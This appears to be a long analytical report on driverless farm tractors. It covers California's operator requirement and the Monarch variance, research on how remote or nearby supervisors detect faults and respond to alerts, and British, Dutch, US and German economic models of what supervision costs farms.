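When the committee looked for injury figures for driverless tractors, it found hardly any, either from California or from other countries, mainly because accident records rarely distinguish these machines from conventional tractors. An injury caused by a driverless tractor might be recorded only as a tractor accident, so the absence of recorded injuries is very weak evidence of safety. Even a complete count would need to be compared with the hours the machines had worked around people.

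At the committee's first meeting, John Shutske, a farm-safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested more useful records, according to Agri-Pulse. He distinguished between knowing how long a machine ran without an incident and knowing how it avoided one. To show how a machine avoided an incident, manufacturers would need to record what its sensors detected and how it responded. With such records, a few hundred hours of operation around workers could have been more informative than Monarch's 1,300 hours.

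### What growers and unions disagree about

Growers emphasise the danger to the driver. In its petition, Monarch attributed about a third of farm deaths each year to tractor accidents. Drivers can also be exposed to pesticides while spraying. Little argued that removing the operator eliminates the hazard, which is true of rollovers and largely true of spraying.

It is not true for people on foot, who are the unions' main concern. Anne Katten of the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation, which advocates for farmworkers, warned that dust and mud could block cameras and that branches could damage them. In response to a union demand for a driver on every tractor, Chris Laszcz-Davis, who represents management on the Board, pointed out that a remote operator would still have some control. This is a weak answer for a worker a few feet from a moving tractor, because the remote operator may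 have two seconds to act or get no alert at all. Remote control is more useful for slower problems, such as a tractor drifting towards a ditch.

The two sides also disagree about how automation affects the work. Berg feared that robots would set the pace and push people to work faster, causing more heat illness and strain injuries. Larry Jacobs, who grows organic vegetables on the Central Coast, said that his staff love autonomous tractors and that the machines reduce "back-breaking work". Jacobs has direct experience, but he is also the staff's employer, and Board members had already questioned whether farmworkers speak freely to their employers.

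The debate also covered where better evidence could come from. Mitch Steiger of the California Labor Federation complained that the only safety data were the industry's own. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers replied that unions were asking for data from Californian workplaces that nobody could legally collect. David Harrison, a union representative on the Board, did not want to put employees at risk to collect data.

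Miiller is right that the rule prevents ordinary driverless trials among workers, but it still allows some useful trials because it requires an operator without banning automation. A farm could keep an operator aboard while a tractor drives itself near a crew, and record every person the cameras detected, every person they missed and every time the operator braked. This would measure how often the software misses people before anyone removes the operator, though each tractor would still need a full-time operator who stayed alert. The staff's second option is close to this kind of trial.

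Data from other states could also help. Shutske told the committee that where a trial took place mattered less than whether people trusted its data. He and other safety experts favour combining design standards, recorders for near misses, virtual fences, rules for notifying workers, and a final performance review of models that will operate near people.

Vougioukas, who had said in 2019 that a driver was still necessary, told the Board in 2022 that California needed the tractors "urgently". He also warned that some kinds of accident would appear only after many machines had worked in varied conditions for a long time. If so, no trial with three tractors could have found them all, and the state would need good incident reporting after approval as well as tests beforehand.

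Growers object that a long approval process would do harm. Miiller feared that hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA. Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, said start-ups raising money on 18-month timelines could not survive a year's wait for a permit. Little also called it "absurd" that the ban covers farms while similar machines already work without riders in parks and along roadsides. The state now lets companies seek permits for driverless heavy trucks even on public roads, although the Teamsters union is suing over those rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). The comparison with parks has some merit, but a tractor working beside a harvest crew all day poses a different problem from a mower that can wait for people to leave.

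### The rule after Monarch's collapse

Alioto quickly dismissed staff recommendations on the issue, according to the Cal-OSHA Reporter's *California’s Ag Workforce of the Future*. He promised more public input and no early decision.

Monarch, the company whose trial the Board had been waiting for, collapsed. On 19 November 2025 it gave notice that it was laying off 97 workers in Livermore. That month a dealer in Idaho, which had paid more than $770,000 for ten tractors, sued it, alleging that it had misrepresented its autonomous technology. The Miami Herald, which reported the lawsuit, also quoted an account that the tractor bumped into things and "would not stop fast enough". The account is second-hand, but it conflicts with Monarch's report that its trial had no close calls.

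The variance reached its five-year limit on 6 August 2026. Cal/OSHA had the power to extend it, but no extension has been publicly reported. The Robot Report had described a plan to evaluate the rule at that point using the trial's data, but the question about workers still could not be answered from those data.

Section 3441(b) was still in force at the end of August 2026. The Mendocino Voice found no notice of rulemaking and no item on autonomous equipment in any Cal/OSHA Standards Board agenda that year. The Board's *Petition Decisions*, a list that runs to April 2026, shows no petition on the rule since Monarch's. The committee had not met since August 2025, and the Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* gave no date for another meeting. Under Cal/OSHA's current reading, a California farm can run a driverless tractor in an empty field, but needs an operator at the controls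 or a variance once employees are in the danger zone. Agtonomy, which makes automation systems for tractors, applied for an experimental variance in January 2025. By late 2025, Monarch was still the only company to have completed the process.

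## Supervising tractors from the field: what a person nearby can see and do

Some laws, such as California's, require an operator at the controls. Elsewhere, a driverless tractor's supervisor can be someone who would have been in the field anyway, as in grain harvest. A combine harvester cuts and threshes the crop and collects the grain in a tank, which it has to empty many times a day. Normally a second person drives a tractor and grain cart alongside, takes the grain while the combine keeps cutting, and hauls it to a truck.

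Engineers have been trying to remove that second driver for more than a decade. AgWired's *Kinze Adds Features to Autonomous Harvest System* (2014) reported that Kinze, an Iowa manufacturer, had just finished field-testing a driverless cart system that was "about ready to hit the fields". Manitoba Co-operator's *Agco autonomous farm equipment rig ready for limited release* (2025) reported that PTx, a division of the machinery maker AGCO, was preparing a rival system, OutRun, for limited commercial sale. OutRun is a kit that farmers add to a tractor they already own.

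### One unloading cycle

Before work starts, the combine driver or farm manager uses an iPad to set the tractor's paths, waiting place and unloading zone (University of Nebraska–Lincoln, *Ties between Canadian startup, Nebraska U lead to new tech facility*). The driver can also draw no-go areas around terraces and holes (AgWeb, *No More Waiting*), and can set the cart's speed and mark slow zones (PTx Trimble, *OutRun harvest autonomous technology*).

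The cart then waits while the driver harvests. When the combine's tank is filling up, the driver calls the cart from the tablet, and the tractor drives itself over at up to 15 mph, staying on ground the combine has already cut so that it does not flatten standing crop. The two machines then have to stay aligned while grain pours into the cart. In Case IH's planned version, the combine takes over the tractor's steering and matches the two speeds. During the transfer, the driver has to watch the crop ahead, the falling grain and the level in the cart. Once the cart is full, the driver sends it to the truck.

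PTx's *OutRun harvest with autonomous technology* states that an operator still has to unload the autonomous tractor's cart into the truck. Case IH suggests that the freed cart driver could start on autumn tillage, but that only works if somebody else, such as the truck driver, empties the cart. Suppose that each hour the combine driver spends half a minute on each of four calls, and somebody spends five minutes emptying each of two cartloads. That makes 12 minutes of work, 10 of them spent unloading, or 0.2 human hours per machine hour, compared with 1 for a cart with its own driver.

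A stop command sent from the combine takes time to reach the tractor, which covers 22 feet every second at 15 mph. The driver is also steering the combine, so the tablet reports the tractor's fuel level and engine fault codes.

OutRun first fitted John Deere 8R tractors dating from 2014 onwards, with one cart kit per combine. In 2026 it also fits AGCO's own Fendt 900 series, and a tillage version for those tractors goes on sale, according to Food Industry Network's *OutRun tillage automation system released*. *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026) describes the tillage version as a digital driver that plans and carries out a simple field task with little human input. A grain cart always has a combine driver close by because it only works alongside a combine, but a tillage tractor can work alone in a field, so the farmer has to decide whether anybody stays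 to supervise it.

### In the next machine or at the field edge

Researchers at the University of Manitoba have studied that decision for years. *Real-Time Sensory Information for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, by Mann, Edet and colleagues, compares four places for the supervisor: in another machine in the same field, at the field edge, in the farm office, and off the farm. The first two count as in-field supervision here, but they have different weaknesses.

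The combine driver probably responds soonest. But if the driverless tractor breaks down, the driver has to stop the combine to deal with it, and the whole harvest may stop. A supervisor at the field edge is not driving anything, so they can bring supplies, make repairs and answer alerts while the other machines keep working. The farm has to pay for the supervisor's time, though they can do other jobs between alerts.

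Edet (2021), in *Design of an interface for remotely supervised autonomous agricultural sprayers*, compared the four options in pairs and judged the field edge the most viable. Mann and colleagues apply that result specifically to large grain farms. Edet's result is a structured judgement about convenience, labour and response, and nobody timed supervisors in the four places. A farm with one combine and one cart could reasonably choose differently, since using its combine driver as the supervisor costs nothing extra.

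### What supervisors look at

A supervisor who is not on the machine relies partly on a screen, and the Manitoba group has tested what it should show. Panfilov (2017), in *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision*, sat 17 volunteers in front of a simulated crop sprayer. One monitor showed video from four cameras, and the other showed a map and gauges for readings such as speed, blocked nozzles and the height of the boom (the long arm that carries the nozzles). Each person did 24 trials of about two minutes, half with video and half without, and used a paper form to mark every fault they noticed.

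At first the volunteers divided their time about equally between the two monitors, but by the end they were spending almost 70 per cent of it on the gauges. Their answers were correct 93 per cent of the time without video, compared with 84 per cent with it. Panfilov attributes this to the video splitting their attention without helping them much.

Some faults appeared only on the video, to simulate a failed sensor. Participants caught 35 per cent of the blocked nozzles shown this way, 27 per cent of the wrong speeds, under 3 per cent of the wrong boom heights, and none of the times the sprayer strayed from its path. This is the study's most worrying result, because cameras are supposed to cover for failed sensors, and participants missed most of these faults even though they knew they might appear.

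A newer experiment seems to contradict Panfilov's. In *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, Nunoo (2025) gave 20 people with no farming experience two ten-minute trials on a similar simulator, with eight faults in each. They identified 94 per cent of the faults correctly with video of the spray booms and 79 per cent without it. They took about three seconds to respond in both cases.

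The two results may be compatible. In Nunoo's trials, the gauges showed every fault that appeared on the video, so participants could notice a red light and then check the boom. In Panfilov's hardest trials, participants had to find the fault in the pictures with no such prompt. If this explains the results, video is useful for confirming a fault but poor for discovering one. The participants' preferences fit this explanation, since 82 per cent of Panfilov's and 75 per cent of Nunoo's wanted video on demand rather than all the time.

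Other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Panfilov's volunteers had to keep up with four camera views and fill in a paper form, while Nunoo's clicked on the screen. Nunoo's statistical test also treated 320 answers from 20 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Both researchers filmed a small sprayer behind a lawn tractor on a university lawn, where there was no dust or crop and nothing was at stake.

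### Getting a busy person's attention

Supervisors who cannot watch all the time depend more on alerts than on the picture. Mann and colleagues describe an experiment that tested seven kinds of warning, using sight, sound and touch separately and in every combination. Participants played a game on one screen while a simulated sprayer ran on another, and pressed a button when they noticed a warning. The researchers played tractor noise, call-centre noise or nothing, to imitate places a supervisor might be. Participants responded fastest to a visual warning combined with a vibration in all three conditions, but the advantage was statistically significant only with tractor noise.

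The group then ran a more realistic version, reported in *Assessment of Warning Modalities for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (Ezeagba, 2025). Twenty-five people, 14 of whom had farming experience, took part in a real tractor cab in the laboratory. They used an upper monitor to search the internet for answers to farming questions while the sprayer simulation ran on a lower one. Warnings came as a message on the screen plus either a sound or a vibrating wristband. Ezeagba played a recording of a working combine at 78 decibels to simulate supervising while driving another machine, and kept the cab quiet to simulate supervising from near the field.

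Responses took about 2.5 seconds in every condition. People responded roughly 35 milliseconds faster to vibration than to sound, and the difference was significant in the quiet cab but not in the noisy one, the reverse of the earlier finding. In another of Ezeagba's experiments, participants without farming experience responded faster to the warnings with sound. So the evidence doesn't favour either signal consistently. Three-quarters of the people in the cab preferred vibration, which is a decent reason to offer it. The faster response is a weaker reason, because a tractor at 15 mph travels less than a foot in 35 milliseconds.

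The 2.5 seconds matter much more because the tractor would cover 55 feet in that time, and the participants had only acknowledged the alert, without working out what was wrong or choosing a command. The 16 participants with eye-tracking data looked towards the warning within about half a second on average, so most of the delay came after it had caught their attention. Neither a louder alarm nor standing closer would remove that delay. Ezeagba varied the noise but not the distance, and people were about equally slow in both settings.

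Watching continuously helps a little. In the seven-warning experiment, participants who had no game to play responded faster to every type of warning. But most of them also yawned, blinked a lot or fidgeted, even in a short laboratory session. The operator in Tempe had the same problem for hours at a time. A farmer who has to watch a tractor all day also gains little from automating it.

### What nearness adds

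None of these experiments let anyone see or hear a real machine, which is the main advantage of being nearby. Mann and colleagues note that operators can often detect an existing or developing fault from a change in sound. Ezeagba gives the example of a threshing unit, which sounds different when it is taking in too much crop. Someone at the field edge may hear a tractor labouring, smell burning or see that a strip of soil behind the implement looks wrong, even if no sensor has been fitted to detect these problems.

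The combine driver notices less than you might expect of someone nearby, because they sit in a closed cab and mostly hear their own machine. They can see the cart clearly when it is alongside, but it may be on the far side of the field for the rest of the cycle. They are well placed to notice grain missing the cart, but not a hot wheel bearing as the cart drives away.

Microphones could replace some of the supervisor's listening. In one experiment reported by Mann and colleagues, researchers recorded sound near a combine's straw chopper and trained a neural network to distinguish three states: engine running, threshing, and threshing at 80 per cent of capacity. With long enough samples, the network was right about 99 per cent of the time. But all the recordings came from one machine in one crop under the same conditions, and normal threshing is easier to recognise than the first squeal of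 a bearing.

A nearby person can also look directly at the tractor when the video link is poor. In another Manitoba test, a camera on a riding mower sent video over distances of 200 to 600 metres. The delay was under 0.3 seconds in most cases, over both mobile and radio links, which is short enough for watching a tractor. But at one site with weak mobile coverage, it reached 86 seconds. With that delay, a tractor moving at 15 mph would be more than a third of a mile from where the screen showed it, and a supervisor in an office may not realise that the picture is old.

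A person nearby can also do physical work within minutes, such as pulling straw out of a blocked implement, replacing a nozzle or driving the tractor out of a soft patch. They can intercept a visitor or a child walking towards the field before the tractor gets near them, which is far more useful than trying to stop the tractor at the last moment. If someone does step out in front, stopping in time depends on the tractor's own sensors and brakes, as it did in Monarch's trial.

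### Obstacles, restarts and lost links

The design standard ISO 18497 therefore covers obstacle protection systems in a separate part, Part 2. The current edition, published in July 2024, replaced a single document from 2018. Part 1 sets out general design principles and, according to ISO (2024), guides manufacturers on what to tell users about safe working practices and remaining risks. Further parts cover autonomous operating zones and verification methods.

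Part 1 is meant to help people write more specific safety requirements, so a farmer cannot learn from it how far away a particular tractor will detect a child. The manufacturer's account of the remaining risks is the place to look. Part 2 excludes public roads and machines made before its publication (Institute for Standardization of Serbia, 2024). It therefore does not cover a tractor driving itself along a public road between fields, and it may not cover a new kit on an old tractor. OutRun, for example, fits tractors built as early as 2014. A farmer who buys such a kit for an old tractor should ask the supplier which safety requirements the combination meets.

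After a machine stops for a possible obstacle, someone has to decide whether it can go on. Mann and colleagues describe an orchard system in which the tractor stops and sends a warning when it detects something in its way. A supervisor then looks at the video and either lets the tractor continue, if it was a false alarm, or sends a worker to remove the obstacle. The supervisor is not expected to watch the video at other times. Panfilov cites a test in which this system raised productivity by about 30 per cent over manual driving, partly because the tractors kept a constant speed and took no breaks.

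Restarting a tractor needs more care when people are close to it. If one person is clearing a blockage while another holds the tablet, the person with the tablet must not be able to set the tractor moving. In-field supervision makes this situation more likely because it puts people near the implement. If both the combine driver and the manager can command the tractor, the farm has to settle who may restart it. The simplest rule is that whoever goes to the machine disables it first and is the only one who can re-enable it.

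If a tractor loses contact with its supervisor, it must either stop by itself or be able to carry on safely without one. Stopping is more cautious, but where coverage is as bad as at the worst Manitoba site, a tractor that stops at every interruption may not get much done. Having someone at the field edge makes stopping practical, because they can check the ground and restart the tractor in minutes.

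### Japan's move from the field edge to the control room

Japan started with nearby supervision. Safety guidelines issued by its agriculture ministry in 2017 covered unmanned tractors watched by a person in or beside the field. Hokkaido University and the telecommunications company NTT later tested remote supervision at Iwamizawa, on the northern island of Hokkaido. People in a monitoring centre used mobile networks, including 5G, to follow several robot tractors working in separate fields.

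The trials showed that the remote arrangement can work technically, but not that it saves labour over a season, since someone still has to drive out to any tractor that gets stuck.

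## What supervision costs a farm: models from Britain and the United States

Few farms have run driverless tractors for long, so most estimates of the labour they save over a season come from economic models. A model can include costs that a short trial leaves out, such as the price of the autonomy equipment and the crop a farm loses by planting late. But the estimates depend heavily on how much human time each machine needs, and economists have assumed anything from no supervision to constant supervision.

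### How a farm linear programme works

Most of these models are linear programmes, which find the most profitable plan when several resources are limited. Suppose a farm has 100 hectares of land and 300 hours of labour in autumn. Wheat earns £600 a hectare after seed, fertiliser and other variable costs, and takes four hours of autumn work. Barley earns £450 and takes two hours. If the farm grows W hectares of wheat and B hectares of barley, the problem is:

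maximise 600W + 450B

subject to W + B ≤ 100 (land) and 4W + 2B ≤ 300 (labour).

Growing only wheat would take 400 hours, more than the farm has. Growing only barley would earn £45,000 and leave 100 hours unused. The best plan is 50 hectares of each, which uses all the land and labour and earns £52,500. With one more hour of labour, the farm could switch half a hectare from barley to wheat and earn another £75. Economists call this £75 the shadow price of labour, and it is the most the farm should pay for that extra hour.

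Lowenberg-DeBoer, Franklin and colleagues (2021), in *Economics of autonomous equipment for arable farms*, built a larger version for British grain farms. They used data from Hands Free Hectare, a project in which engineers at Harper Adams University grew cereals using small conventional farm machines fitted with satellite positioning and drone autopilot software. The model limits labour and machine time month by month, based on the number of days with weather fit for fieldwork that a farmer can expect in four years out of five. Machines with drivers work up to 10 hours a day and autonomous tractors work 22, although night dew limits the grain harvest to 10 hours for both.

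Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues used a single figure for supervision in their model. Based on their experience with the project, they assumed that an autonomous tractor needs six minutes of human time for every hour it works.

### The same intervention time, divided differently

When someone has to travel to a machine to help it, the labour required depends on how often it needs help as well as on the total time spent helping. Suppose a tractor needs help for 10 per cent of its working time, and each call involves a 20-minute round trip. If it needs six minutes of help every hour, each call takes 26 minutes, which comes to 0.43 human hours per machine hour. If it needs 24 minutes of help every four hours, each call takes 44 minutes, which comes to 0.18 human hours per machine hour.

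| Human hours per machine hour | One tractor | Three tractors in one field |
|---|---|---|
| Person always present | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Person called out every hour for 6 minutes | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Person called out every four hours for 24 minutes | 0.18 | 0.18 |

With one tractor, calling somebody out takes less labour than keeping a person in the field, whether the call-outs are hourly or four-hourly. With three, a person who stays in the field takes less labour than hourly call-outs but more than four-hourly ones. Hourly call-outs for three tractors would take 78 minutes of work in every hour, more than one person can do unless some trips serve two tractors.

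### What full-time presence does to small farms

At 10 per cent supervision, the British model favoured autonomous machines on most farms, but saving labour was only part of the reason. These are its results for the largest farm, which has 500 hectares, 450 of them arable:

| Machinery | Human days a year | Cost of the machinery | Cost of growing a tonne of wheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small sets with drivers | 597 | About £272,000 | £137 |
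| Three small autonomous sets | 197 | About £273,000 | £118 |
| One large set with a driver | 122 | About £724,000 | £131 |

The autonomous machines needed a third of the labour of small machines with drivers, but the single large set needed even less. A driver in a big tractor covers a lot of ground in an hour, while each of the small, slow machines needs the 10 per cent supervision. People also still had to haul the grain, which on the 284-hectare farm took 45 per cent of the farmer's working time and all of the hired labour. The autonomous farm grew the cheapest wheat because it could use small, inexpensive machinery without paying a driver for each machine.

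In a second paper, *Lessons to be learned in adoption of autonomous equipment for field crops*, Lowenberg-DeBoer, Behrendt and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the law requires more supervision. They ran the model with supervision at 10, 50 and 100 per cent of field time, on farms of 66, 159, 284 and 500 hectares. At 50 per cent, somebody has to stay in the field but gives the robots only half their attention, and could do paperwork in a vehicle at the field edge the rest of the time. At 100 per cent, supervision takes all of their time. In both cases, one person supervises all of the farm's robots, which are always in the field together.

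With full-time supervision, wheat cost more to grow than with conventional machinery on the 66-hectare farm, but about £11 a tonne less on the 500-hectare farm. The paper concludes that requiring full-time, on-site supervision removes almost all the benefit of autonomy for small and medium farms. A 50 per cent requirement reduced the benefit much less, and the original study's overall results still held with supervision up to that level.

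The smallest farm does badly because it has only one set of machines. Its full-time supervisor replaces one driver, so the farm saves no labour. It has also spent about £23,000 on satellite guidance and autopilot software. On the 500-hectare farm, one supervisor replaces the drivers of three sets.

Even at 10 per cent supervision, autonomy had no clear advantage for the smallest farm. Driving the small tractor took the farmer 79 days a year and left a return of £15,846. The autonomous version took 26 days and left £12,301. The farmer therefore gave up about £67 for each day saved, slightly less than the £78 cost of eight hours of hired labour in the model. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the farmer would use the time.

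Supervision rules therefore affect how strongly costs favour large farms. With conventional machinery, wheat cost £37 a tonne more to grow on the smallest farm than on the largest. Autonomous machines at 10 per cent supervision narrowed the gap to £22. With full-time supervision the gap was £43, even though this calculation assumed that lighter machines would compact the soil less and so raise yields by 10 per cent. Nobody had yet tested that assumption in the field. A rule meant to protect people in the field could thus also encourage farms to merge.

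The paper compares its 100 per cent case to California's section 3441(b). Under that rule, however, a large farm could not have one person supervise three tractors, so it too would lose most of its advantage. Shockley (2021) modelled on-site supervision and a speed limit for American farms, and found that these rules made autonomous machinery less profitable and, in some scenarios, no longer a viable alternative to conventional machinery.

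Fencing people out would be no cheaper for a small farm. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues priced a 1.9-metre deer fence around a four-hectare field at about £9,070. Fencing the whole 66-hectare farm would cost about £136,000, compared with about £91,000 for its autonomous machines. Larger or adjoining fields would need less fence per hectare.

### When it pays to stay in the field

In *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots* (2022), Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues asked how much supervision would be most profitable if no law required any. They ran the Harper Adams model for four scenarios in which robots needed different amounts of human intervention, and compared these with two baselines to find the points at which a farmer should switch from remote to on-site supervision. The most profitable level ranged from 13 to 85 per cent of the robots' field time, depending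 on how many interventions the job needed, where the supervisor was, and how many robots were working.

The call-out example shows why these three factors matter. Counting only labour, it is cheaper to keep somebody in the field when:

number of machines × calls per machine per hour × minutes per call, including travel > 60.

Staying in the field becomes cheaper at three machines if each needs a 26-minute call every hour, and at six if each needs a 44-minute call every four hours. If the supervisor's base were an hour's round trip away instead of 20 minutes, an hourly call would take 66 minutes, and staying would be cheaper even with one machine. If other work in the field fills half of the supervisor's time, the threshold falls from 60 minutes of calls per hour to 30.

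The formula leaves out the cost of a machine standing idle while it waits for help, which can exceed the wages. In the original British study, an extra eight hours of autonomous tractor time in October was worth about £624 to the 284-hectare farm, or £78 an hour, because the tractors were already working 22 hours a day to plant winter crops. If a tractor stops once an hour and waits ten minutes for someone to arrive, the farm loses about £13 of tractor time and pays about £4 for the call-out, so it would be cheaper to pay somebody £9.75 to stay beside the tractor for the hour. In November the same eight hours were worth only £42, so the delay would cost less than £1 and calling somebody out would be cheaper.

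These sums combine the model's prices with an invented breakdown rate, so they aren't a reliable guide to any particular tractor. But they suggest that the best arrangement can change within a season. A farm might reasonably keep someone in the field at planting time and rely on phone alerts a month later.

At the upper end of Maritan and colleagues' range, a robot is so unreliable that it is worth supervising for 85 per cent of its field time, and it saves little labour whatever the law requires. The paper therefore makes reliability a priority for manufacturers. The range also gives regulators reason to be wary of one fixed percentage, because the best level of supervision for a robot that seldom stops could be far too low for one that stops every few minutes.

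### Being available and paying attention

A Dutch study found a similar limit and raised a problem that the British percentages don't show. *Optimal use of agricultural robot in arable crop rotation* (Ørum, Tamirat and colleagues, 2023) modelled a 200-hectare farm that could use a robot alongside its tractor for jobs such as sowing, hoeing and spot spraying. With the tractor alone, these jobs took 657 hours of labour a year. Adding the robot cut this to 516 hours if it needed five minutes of remote supervision per working hour, and to 611 hours if it needed 15 minutes. If it needed 30 minutes, the jobs took 669 hours, more than with the tractor alone.

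The robot can increase labour even though nobody drives it, because it is slow and only three metres wide. With five minutes' supervision, the farm's machines worked 839 hours a year instead of 508. People also spent ten minutes on maintenance for each hour a machine worked, and each move between fields took half an hour with the robot and six minutes with the tractor. The five minutes of supervision were therefore a small part of the human time the robot needed.

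Ørum and colleagues assumed that a person could supervise only one robot at a time and was available for 40 hours a week. This limited the robot to 40 hours of work a week in May, although it needed attention for little more than three of those hours. When they removed the limit, robot work in May rose to 92 hours a week and the farm's annual labour fell to 458 hours. If one person could monitor five robots, the best plan used robots for every job in the study.

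These labour totals include the time a person spends attending to a robot, but not the time spent on call. If supervision takes 10 per cent of its working time, a British tractor that works 22 hours a day needs only 2.2 hours of attention, but some of that may be needed at three in the morning. A farmer willing to be woken can provide it cheaply. A farm that pays a night supervisor to wait for alerts will save much less, unless that person covers many machines. The night-time running that Sabanto's founder described avoids this cost because nobody watches, so a stopped tractor may stay idle until morning.

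In every scenario, even without a charge for waiting, the robot was worth less to the Dutch farm than its estimated price of €150,000. The exact shortfall is uncertain because the model included prices for some robot implements that were not yet on sale.

### A large farm in Indiana

A possible advantage of autonomy on large American farms is that one supervisor could cover several big machines. *The economics of US row crop production with large-scale autonomous machines* (Strine, Fiechter and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025) adapts the British model to a 2,610-hectare farm in Indiana that grows equal areas of maize and soybeans. The farm has two large tractors, a combine harvester and a self-propelled sprayer. Either people drive these machines or the farmer pays to make them autonomous, so unlike the British farm, this one can't save money by switching to smaller machinery.

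Strine and colleagues ran 72,026 combinations of seven assumptions: intervention time, field efficiency, hardware cost, subscription fee, wages, working hours per day, and whether the farm could hire anyone. In the case they considered most likely in the near future, an autonomous machine needs human attention 10 per cent of the time, is 80 per cent as efficient as one with a driver, and works 18 hours a day instead of 12. The hardware costs $40,000 per machine, and the farmer also pays a subscription fee of $7.41 per hectare for each operation. In the best case, autonomous machines are as efficient as those with drivers, work 21 hours a day and cost less to equip, and the fee is $2.47 per hectare.

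The results below assume a wage of $30 an hour wherever labour is available. The return is what remains after other costs to pay for the owner's labour, land, management and risk.

| Case | Hired hours a year | Change in return per hectare | Hectares farmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 1,536 | Baseline | 2,610 |
| Autonomous, likely case | 131 | −$63.41 | 2,610 |
| Autonomous, best case | 67 | −$7.70 | 2,610 |
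| Autonomous, likely case, no subscription fee | 131 | +$4.68 | 2,610 |
| Autonomous, best case, no subscription fee | 67 | +$15.02 | 2,610 |
| Drivers, but nobody to hire | 0 | −$1,631.20 | 1,084 |
| Autonomous, likely case, nobody to hire | 0 | −$81.60 | 2,610 |

In the likely case, the farm cuts its hired labour by more than 90 per cent and still loses money. The 1,405 hours it saves are worth about $42,000, or $16 a hectare, but the subscription costs about $68 a hectare because the farmer pays the fee again for every operation. Big machinery had already removed most of the labour, leaving about 35 minutes of hired work per hectare per year, so even eliminating all of it would save less than $18 a hectare.

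The fall from 1,536 to 131 hours covers only hired work. The owner also works on the farm, without a wage, and can take on some of the supervision, so total human hours probably fall by a smaller proportion.

Removing the fee made autonomy slightly profitable in both cases. Strine and colleagues calculated that, with the fees in place, autonomous machines would have to be more efficient than human drivers to be profitable on a farm that could hire labour. The 80 per cent figure is uncertain because it is based on anecdotes about current machines. In a Canadian case study they cite, one autonomous platform performed about as well as conventional machinery.

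Every case that came close to making a profit assumed an intervention time of 10 per cent, the lowest level in the study. If the machines need more help than that, or a regulator requires more supervision, the results get worse.

Autonomy would eventually pay if wages rose high enough. In the best case, labour would have to cost more than $44 an hour, according to AgWeb's *How Does Autonomous Machinery Stack Up Against Labor Costs*. By a rough calculation, going autonomous loses the farm about $20,000 a year and saves 1,469 hours of labour, so each of those hours would have to cost nearly $14 more than the current $30 for the farm to break even. Under today's performance assumptions, which are the relevant ones for a farmer deciding whether to buy now, the wage would have to exceed $140 an hour, according to Fiechter and Strine (2026), in *Are Autonomous Farm Machines Economically Ready Yet?*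 The same rough calculation for the likely case gives just under $150.

### When there is nobody to hire

A severe labour shortage reverses the result. If the owner can't hire anybody, they can farm only 1,084 hectares with conventional machines, but the farm still pays the fixed costs of machinery meant for 2,610. With autonomous machines the owner can farm all 2,610 hectares, and in the likely case the farm ends up about $1,550 a hectare better off than with conventional ones.

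The size of this advantage depends on an extreme comparison. A real farmer who could hire nobody might rent out land, sell a tractor or pay a contractor, and would lose less than in the model. The model also treats labour as either fully available or absent. Many farms are probably in between, for example with enough drivers for most of the year but too few at harvest, and the study does not estimate what autonomy would be worth to them.

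Some owners might prefer to work alone even when they could hire drivers. In the likely case, this would cost about $213,000 a year compared with employing them. That is a lot to pay to avoid recruiting and managing staff, but Strine and colleagues note that some dairy farmers bought milking robots mainly for a more flexible schedule.

Autonomy may also let a farm cover more land with the same machines. When the Indiana farm could expand in the model, conventional machines covered up to 3,262 hectares and autonomous machines up to 3,528 in the likely case, which earned the farm about $107,000 more a year. This assumed that the extra work did not wear the machines out faster. When machinery costs rose in proportion to the area farmed, the autonomous farm earned about $85,000 less than the conventional one. The real difference is probably somewhere between these two results, and nobody yet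 knows what a heavily used autonomous tractor will sell for. In the best case, the autonomous farm covered 4,699 hectares and was profitable under both assumptions.

### A weeding robot that needs more skilled labour

If a study counts only hired hours, work that moves from hired staff to the owner can look like a labour saving. *An economic, environmental, and social analysis of autonomous mechanical weeding* (Maritan, Spykman and colleagues, 2025) counts the owner's hours too. It models sugar beet on a 36.9-hectare farm in Bavaria, grown with the FarmDroid FD20, a solar-powered robot that sows and weeds at about 1 km/h. The robot replaces most of the herbicide if the farm is conventional, and tractor hoeing and most of the hand weeding if it is organic.

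On the conventional farm, the family's skilled labour rose from less than half a day to 2.2–2.5 days per hectare of beet. Eight slow passes with a robot, plus an extra pass to prepare the ground, replaced two quick passes with a sprayer. European law now allows remote supervision of the robot in fields, but someone still has to check on it regularly, deal with stoppages and move it between fields on a trailer.

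Family labour on the organic farm also rose, from about 0.8 days per hectare to between 3.3 and 3.6. But hired hand weeding fell from 18 days to 2.7, so total labour fell from nearly 19 days to a little over six. The same robot therefore multiplied labour by about five on one farm and cut it by two-thirds on the other. This was mainly because it replaced spraying, which takes very little labour, on the first farm and hand weeding, which takes a great deal, on the second.

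The financial results followed the same pattern. After all costs except the family's own labour, land, management and risk, the conventional farm went from an average return of €8,663 a year to a loss of €2,750. The organic farm's return rose from €7,577 to €10,373. As in Indiana, a labour shortage strengthened the case for autonomy. If only two of the usual four seasonal workers were available, the organic farm with the robot kept its full gross return, while the farm without it lost up to 70 per cent.

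Looking after a robot could be more pleasant for the organic farmer than recruiting and managing a weeding crew, as Maritan and colleagues suggest, but it is extra work for a family that, in this model, also has off-farm jobs. The amount of extra work is uncertain because the 13 robot passes on the organic farm came from a dealer's recommendation. A farmer could skip some passes at the risk of more weeds, but the model does not simulate how weeds grow.

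This study is a useful check on the British and Indiana results. In those models, robots eliminate most of a tractor driver's hours. But supervising a robot can take longer than the original job if that job was already quick, or if the robot works so slowly that it needs many more hours in the field.

### Injuries and rare failures

None of these models includes the cost of injuries or of rare, severe failures. Supervision has value in them only because it keeps machines working, so the most profitable plan has just enough to deal with stoppages. Maritan and colleagues' range of 13 to 85 per cent therefore does not show how much supervision would be safe. The models also leave out the safety benefits of removing the driver.

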